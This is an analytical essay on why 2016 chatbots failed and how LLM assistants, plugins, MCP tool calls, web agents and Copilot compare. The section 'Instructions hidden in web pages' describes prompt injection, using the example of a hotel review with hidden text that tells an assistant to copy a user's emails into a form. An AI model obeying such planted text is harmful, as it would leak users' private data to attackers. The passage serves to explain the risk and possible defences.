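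Grover tested the idea by comparing two ways of ordering pizza. Microsoft's website for the Bot Framework showed a sample conversation with a pizza bot, in which he counted over 73 taps by the customer, most of them to type letters. He then ordered from Pizza Hut's WeChat account in 16 taps, six of which were for his PIN. The page showed the price, the number of slices and the delivery address. He argued that WeChat's advantage over an ordinary app was that he didn't have to install anything, create an account or enter card details, and that this advantage had nothing to do with conversation.

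The count is a little unfair, because a customer who speaks doesn't type, and Microsoft's conversation was an advertisement. But the argument doesn't depend on the count. Grover's account could explain why Qi Lu's mother, in Nadella's keynote story, found WeChat easier than websites and apps.

Grover's evidence also partly supports the claim about apps. Millions of Chinese businesses reached customers inside a messaging app without the customers installing anything, but they offered something closer to a website than to a bot.

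### Plugins, GPTs and apps inside ChatGPT

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a fairly good test of how much poor language software had been to blame for the failure of the 2016 bots. It understood ordinary requests far better than they had, and within four months OpenAI let other companies offer their services through it.

These add-ons, called plugins, launched in March 2023. Companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Kayak built them, and the plugin store eventually held a little more than 1,000. They did not catch on. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that they "don't have product market fit", meaning too few people wanted them. OpenAI later asked the publisher to take the interview down. According to a notice copied into the forum thread *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, OpenAI blocked new conversations with plugins on 19 March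 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April.

The programmer Simon Willison had a similar experience. He wrote in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* that he used ChatGPT's own web browsing and programming features every day, but that no outside company's plugin had become a habit. He quoted Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website. People had made almost exactly the same complaint about Messenger's bots, even though ChatGPT was much better at understanding its users. The models of 2023 still made plenty of mistakes, so their handling of language may still have been part of the problem, but the similarity suggests that the 2016 bots would have struggled even with much better software.

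OpenAI's next attempt was GPTs, versions of ChatGPT customized with instructions and, optionally, connections to other services. The GPT Store opened in January 2024 with hundreds of thousands of them, according to DragApp's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*. That is similar to the number of Messenger bots at their peak, and it has the same weakness as a measure of use, because a GPT takes little effort to make and may have no users besides its maker.

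OpenAI opened an app store inside ChatGPT in December 2025. At DevDay, its developer conference, on 29 September 2026, it announced plugin extensions, which outside companies can build. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes them as full apps inside ChatGPT, with a directory and automatic recommendations. If ChatGPT detects during a conversation that an app could help, it suggests the app, and the user can connect it immediately.

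Automatic suggestions are a more promising solution to the discovery problem than anything Microsoft or Facebook tried, because users don't need to know an app exists. They also give OpenAI a lot of power over which company gets the customer. Altman presented this to developers as a benefit: "We want to help people discover what you build", as quoted in Digital Journal's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026).

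The new apps appear in ChatGPT's sidebar and have interactive panels that people can use while they chat. This is close to the design Grover described, with ordinary screens inside a chat program. However, 張 (2026) noted in *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式*, citing the technology site TechCrunch, that OpenAI had announced no billing or revenue sharing comparable to an app store's. Grover credited easy payment as one of the main reasons for WeChat's success.

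It is too early to know whether people will use these apps much. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) offers developers access to 1.2 billion weekly users, but that figure includes everyone who uses ChatGPT for any purpose. *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, judged that ChatGPT had not yet reached its potential as a way to find and use apps.

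To sell through chat on Messenger, a shop had to run a bot and teach it to answer customers. In November 2026 OpenAI was testing a service that lets verified businesses manage their profiles and product listings in ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Links ChatGPT for Sales to More Than 20 Business Apps* (2026). A shop that only supplies listings doesn't need its own bot, because ChatGPT can discuss the products with the customer.

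### "The new apps are agents"

Nadella has never dropped his claim about apps. In May 2018, when Microsoft's bots already looked rather unpopular, he reminded developers that he had called bots the new applications and predicted that every company would build an agent under its own brand. In June 2026, after that year's Build conference, he told Stratechery that "the new apps are agents" in *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*.

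The sentence resembles the one from 2016 but refers to a different product. A bot in 2016 responded to a customer's message by taking an order or looking something up. An agent can work through a long task without a person guiding each step, and Nadella was talking about agents for programming, security and office work. He described companies with a thousand of them running day and night. Most of these would not be taking orders from customers.

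Microsoft's Agent 365, a service for managing companies' agents, had 50 million of them in its care in November 2026, according to *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Constantin, 2026). That is over 1,600 times the 30,000 active bots of 2018.

But the 50 million figure counts agents regardless of how much they are used. An agent that an employee made and forgot adds as much to the total as one that handles thousands of invoices a day. Microsoft's bot platform once had ten developers for every active bot, which is a good reason to be careful with such figures. Spending would be more informative, and Nadella said that customers won't pay for usage that creates no value for them.

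### Whether apps have gone away

Apps have not gone away, and the companies that sell agents still sell apps and connect their agents to them. OpenAI's new marketplace for businesses sells software from Adobe, Salesforce, Figma and more than two dozen other partners. OpenAI's always-on agents, Dots, can connect to over 4,000 apps. ChatGPT for Sales, launched in November 2026, works with companies' existing Salesforce and HubSpot systems. Microsoft has put Word and Excel inside Copilot and added a tool that turns plain-language descriptions into working apps.

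When Stratechery's interviewer asked Nadella whether software was dead, he answered that it was alive but needed rebuilding. He explained that business software has usually combined data, the rules for handling it and the screens people use. Microsoft had sold the three together, mostly at a price per user. An agent can work with the data without anyone opening the screens, so Nadella wants to charge for usage as well.

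A salesperson who asks an agent to update a customer's record may not open Salesforce at all that day. For the salesperson, the agent has replaced the app, but Salesforce still holds the record, enforces the rules and charges for its software. Agents could therefore take over much of what people do in apps without putting many software companies out of business, though those that charge per user may lose revenue.

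Nadella's interpretation, that agents take the role of apps, fits office work reasonably well. For consumer use, I expect most people who read the evidence to conclude instead that a single general assistant has absorbed much of the work once meant for thousands of bots.

MarTech's *Inside chatbots' year of growing pains* found early signs of this demand: people came to Messenger's bots expecting something as general as Siri, but got a program that sold flowers. In 2023, Willison likewise kept using the general features and ignored the specialized plugins. Somebody who wants a recipe or a rough holiday plan can now ask ChatGPT instead of using the Whole Foods or Hipmunk bot.

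A general assistant can replace apps that give advice or information more easily than apps that handle transactions. It can suggest a hotel from what it has read, but it has to connect to the hotel's software to confirm that a room is free on Friday and book it.

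## An assistant that calls on other software

The 2016 keynote included a hotel booking of this kind. Lilian Rincon of the Skype team planned a trip to Dublin with Cortana in a Skype chat, and Cortana brought in the Westin bot to book her room. This demonstration came closest, of everything Microsoft showed that day, to what Nadella meant by an assistant as the new browser.

### The trip to Dublin

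Rincon was going to Dublin to speak at Codess, an organization that promotes women in technology. The transcript by Nadella and Myerson shows how the booking went, and each step needed something different from the software:

1. Rincon said "Please block my calendar for Codess from April 10th through April 12th". Cortana had to transcribe the speech, recognize a calendar task and write to her calendar. She hadn't mentioned Dublin, so Cortana took the place from an earlier chat with her boss.
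2. Cortana suggested the Westin bot because Rincon normally stayed at Westin hotels. For this it needed a record of her habits and a way to tell which bots were useful for a trip.
3. Cortana brought the bot into the chat and gave it the place and dates. The two programs had to share a format for these details.
4. The bot offered rooms, Rincon picked one and the bot confirmed it. A real booking would need access to Westin's reservation system, her identity and a way to pay.
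5. The bot left the chat. Cortana suggested contacting a friend in Dublin and drafted the message.

Rincon introduced all this as "our vision". Skype users got bots that day in the Windows, iPhone and Android apps, and developers got a toolkit for making them. But she announced no release date for the part in which Cortana chose a hotel's bot and passed it the details.

Microsoft did offer an invitation-only preview of something simpler for Cortana. A developer registered the situation in which Cortana should suggest a service, the details the service needed, and a link that opened its app or website. The British food delivery company Just Eat did this in 15 minutes, so that Cortana could suggest dinner to someone working late. The shortcut was handy, but somebody at Just Eat had to think of the situation first, and an assistant for everything a person does would need developers to foresee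 a huge number of them.

### What became of M and Cortana

Facebook avoided much of this difficulty with its assistant M by employing people. M's software drafted a reply to each request, and a contractor either sent it or wrote a better one, which was also used to train the software. M booked restaurants and flights, argued with cable companies and once sent parrots to a news organization, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*.

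Contractors answered requests around the clock for more than two years. Marcus, the head of Messenger, had said in November 2015 that M had "a good chance" of reaching a large audience, but Facebook never opened the full service to the public. The Information had put the number of M's users in the thousands, while CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* mentions only "a small pool of test users". Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018.

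Facebook kept the feature of M that suggested stickers, polls and plans during people's chats. When a CNNMoney reporter and a friend were discussing a novel with bloodless corpses, M suggested making dinner plans.

M is decent evidence that an assistant with human help could do useful errands. It also suggests that the software learned too slowly to replace the contractors, whose total wages would have grown with every new user.

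Cortana lasted longer. Microsoft withdrew its iPhone and Android app on 31 March 2021 and the standalone Windows app in August 2023, and removed Cortana from Teams, its workplace chat program, that autumn. In February 2023 Nadella told the Financial Times that voice assistants, including Cortana, Alexa and Siri, "were all dumb as a rock", according to Bove (2023), in *‘They were all dumb as a rock’*. He added that a Microsoft product intended as a "new front-end" for information had failed.

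Nadella was promoting a new AI search assistant at the time, so he had a reason to be harsh about the old ones. Cortana also had a problem besides its lack of intelligence. Bove points out that Apple and Google had the advantage of installing their own assistants on phones. Even if Cortana had been much smarter, users would still have had to download it as an extra app.

### How a language model makes the booking

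An assistant built on an LLM can make the same booking without a developer planning the whole sequence. It relies on tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes so that other software performs an action:

1. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a description in ordinary language. One might be called "search rooms" and need a city, two dates and the number of guests. Another might be called "book room" and need a room code and a form of payment.
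2. The user asks for a hotel for the Dublin conference. The model writes a call to "search rooms", filling in the city and dates from the conversation.
3. The call is only text, so nothing has happened yet. A program around the model checks it, sends it to the hotel's system, and adds the reply to the text the model is working from.
4. The model continues from there. It might show three rooms and ask which one the user prefers, then write a call to "book room". The program can hold that call until the user approves the payment.
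5. If the hotel's system replies that the room has gone, the model can search again or suggest other dates.

The assistant also needs a way to find out what tools a company offers. In November 2024 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to tools and data. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it in 2025. A hotel company that uses MCP runs a program called an MCP server. When an assistant connects, the server sends a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. The assistant's software passes this list to the model and sends the model's tool calls to the server.

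The main benefit of a shared protocol is that it saves labor. If five assistants each needed a custom connection to 100 services, programmers would have to build 500 connections. With a shared protocol, they would need only 105 implementations, one for each assistant and each service.

Microsoft's Bot Connector saved developers work in a similar way in 2016, but it carried messages between people and bots, while MCP carries requests from an assistant to ordinary software. Westin would no longer need a bot that could hold a conversation, because the assistant does the talking. The protocol does not determine which hotel an assistant should recommend, though, and a hotel chain may not want to be one option in another company's list.

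Many businesses offer no such tools, so some agents operate websites as a person would, by clicking and typing. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a model that had to reserve a room at the Legoland Hotel in California through the travel site Orbitz. The model started on the Bing search page, reasoned that going directly to Orbitz would be more reliable than searching, and wrote an action containing the site's address. It then chose each step based on what appeared on the screen.

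### How often web agents succeed

In tests published in 2026, web agents' overall success rates ranged from about 21% to 85%, depending heavily on the tasks and the models. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that Operator, OpenAI's first web agent, completed 68.6% of its tasks on live websites, with 100% success on Apple's site but only 35% on the travel site Booking.com. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, so it is old by the field's standards.

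Newer agents did far better on imitation websites. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), Chung, Byun and colleagues built ten such sites and generated 1,800 tasks. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed 85.3% and 82.7% of the tasks.

Some tasks included decoys that matched the right item in the list of results and differed only in a detail on the item's own page. An agent's first mistake was usually opening the wrong page. The same error could easily affect someone booking a hotel, since two rooms at the same price may have different cancellation terms. Live sites are probably even harder because they have pop-up windows, checks for automated visitors, and changing prices.

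The Dublin trip also involved a calendar, a hotel and a chat program, and working across several applications is harder for agents. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) set agents 300 tasks on 20 imitation applications, including a flight search site and one for lodging. Nearly a third of the tasks required at least two applications, and about a quarter required audio or video. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each running in its maker's own coding agent, tied for first with a score of 62.3%. An agent got credit for a task only if it met every criterion, so a booking with one wrong date would fail.

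The lowest figure, 21.1% for basic navigation in *WebRetriever* (2026), is an average across agents, so it is a poor measure of what the best agent can do.

Even an agent that succeeds 85% of the time would get roughly one booking in seven wrong. A traveller can catch most of these mistakes by reading the details before paying, as the customers of a 2016 pizza bot did when it read back their order. But the agent saves time only if checking its work is quicker than booking without it.

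### Instructions hidden in web pages

Hostile instructions are a more serious risk than ordinary mistakes. An LLM receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from those planted by someone else. For example, a hotel review could contain an instruction for any assistant to copy the user's recent emails into an enquiry form, hidden from the user in white text on a white background. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and models often do, but an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until it works.

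The danger is greatest when an assistant can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A travel assistant with access to email and the web can do all three.

Microsoft's 2016 design was safer in this respect. The Westin bot received a place and some dates, and a cake shop's bot in the same demonstration had to request Rincon's location through Cortana. A form with a few fixed fields leaves little room for a hidden instruction. LLM assistants can do more because they can read almost anything, but this also makes them easier to attack.

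Developers can limit the damage by keeping an agent out of the user's email, restricting the sites it visits, or requiring approval for each payment and message. All of these measures make the agent less convenient, and a user who has to approve twenty steps will probably stop reading them carefully.

### What people use ChatGPT for

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A million people signed up in five days, and it passed 100 million weekly users within a year, according to the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). Growth later slowed, and OpenAI missed an internal target of a billion users by the end of 2025. In July 2026, it announced that it had passed a billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

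By early December 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). No assistant in 2016 was used nearly as widely for asking questions. These figures don't show whether people also use ChatGPT to carry out tasks.

The evidence suggests that people mostly don't use assistants this way. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyzed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using classifier prompts to label each one. Personal use outweighed work in every country. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people delegated a task to ChatGPT did not grow, while the share in which they disclosed something personal while asking for help rose to a fifth or more.

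Delegated tasks probably include writing essays or letters, so bookings and purchases would be only part of that share. People who donate their conversations may also differ from other users, and they may leave out conversations that involve money.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) breaks down conversations by topic. It uses WildChat, a collection of conversations that people let researchers record in return for free use of a chatbot built on OpenAI's models.

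| Topic | Share of Australian conversations |
|---|---|
| Writing | 33.2% |
| Seeking information | 20.2% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% |
| Technical help | 9.0% |
| Everything else | 6.2% |

Writing and practical guidance together make up 48%, and adding information brings the total to 68%. None of the topics is buying or booking. But WildChat's users had a chatbot that couldn't book anything for them, so these figures are better evidence of what people want from a chatbot than of what they would do with an agent.

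Travel companies have better evidence on that point because their customers come to book something. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) used data on 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, which has an LLM assistant called Wendao. Customers turned to it well before placing an order. Among those who used both chat and ordinary search, the most common pattern was to move back and forth between them. Questions about attractions made up 42% of requests to the assistant. Travellers seem to have used chat for questions that are hard to put into a search box, such as what to see, while continuing to use search.

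Ctrip's older customers were more likely to use the assistant than younger ones. This fits Nadella's story about Qi Lu's mother better than it fits the usual finding that young men are the keenest users of chatbots.

The small share of transactions doesn't undermine Nadella's comparison with a browser, since people also use browsers mainly to read. ChatGPT may also call other software when nobody is buying anything, such as when it searches the web to answer a question. The studies do more to weaken his claim that assistants would deal with businesses for their users. Habits could still change quickly. OpenAI offered its Dots agent only to some business customers and to subscribers on its expensive Pro plan until December 2026, when it extended access to a larger group of paying users, according to Eastmoney's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026).

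### Copilot and Microsoft's second attempt

Microsoft's current assistant, Copilot, has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Nadella said in July 2026 that Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with the company's office software, had over 30 million paid seats (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*). ChatGPT has more than three times as many paying subscribers and about 40 times as many weekly users.

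The comparison is rough. A seat is a license, and an employer may pay for one that an employee never uses. The figure also leaves out people who use Copilot for free. Still, Nadella told the 2016 audience that Office had 1.2 billion users. If it has the same number today, 30 million seats equal 2.5% of that total.

In October 2026, Microsoft disclosed that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). It gave no new user total, and without a starting number, nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many people this fast growth represents.

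On 25 September 2026 Microsoft unveiled a redesigned Copilot app that combined chat, longer tasks, a coding tool and an agent called Autopilot. Critics said customers had found Microsoft's many separate Copilot products confusing. A user gives Autopilot a name, a role and a goal, and it can then track deadlines, gather material for meetings and remind colleagues of what they promised. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* that most of the new features were still in testing.

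Herrera described the app as a return to focusing on business customers after years of pursuing consumers as well. Personal errands like those Cortana ran on stage in 2016 are now more the focus of companies such as Meta, whose Muse app lets people create an agent to order food or deal with bank statements.

At Ignite, Microsoft's conference for business technology, on 17 November 2026, Nadella called Copilot "the new operating system for work", as Constantin reported. This comparison is even more ambitious than the one to the browser, but less exact, since Copilot still runs on Windows and other companies' operating systems.

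After three years of adding Copilot to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Microsoft put those apps inside Copilot. A worker can open the assistant, ask for a spreadsheet and edit it there. Copilot's new Home screen brings together quick questions and longer tasks, and is meant to be a "single starting point", according to *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'* (Kelly, 2026).

According to Microsoft's announcement, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026), Home and the Office programs inside Copilot became generally available that day, while Autopilot only began to reach customers through an early-access program. Microsoft is in a much better position here than Cortana was on phones, because it already supplies the documents, calendars and email that office workers need. But it also has to change their decades-old habit of opening Outlook or Word directly, which they can still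 do.
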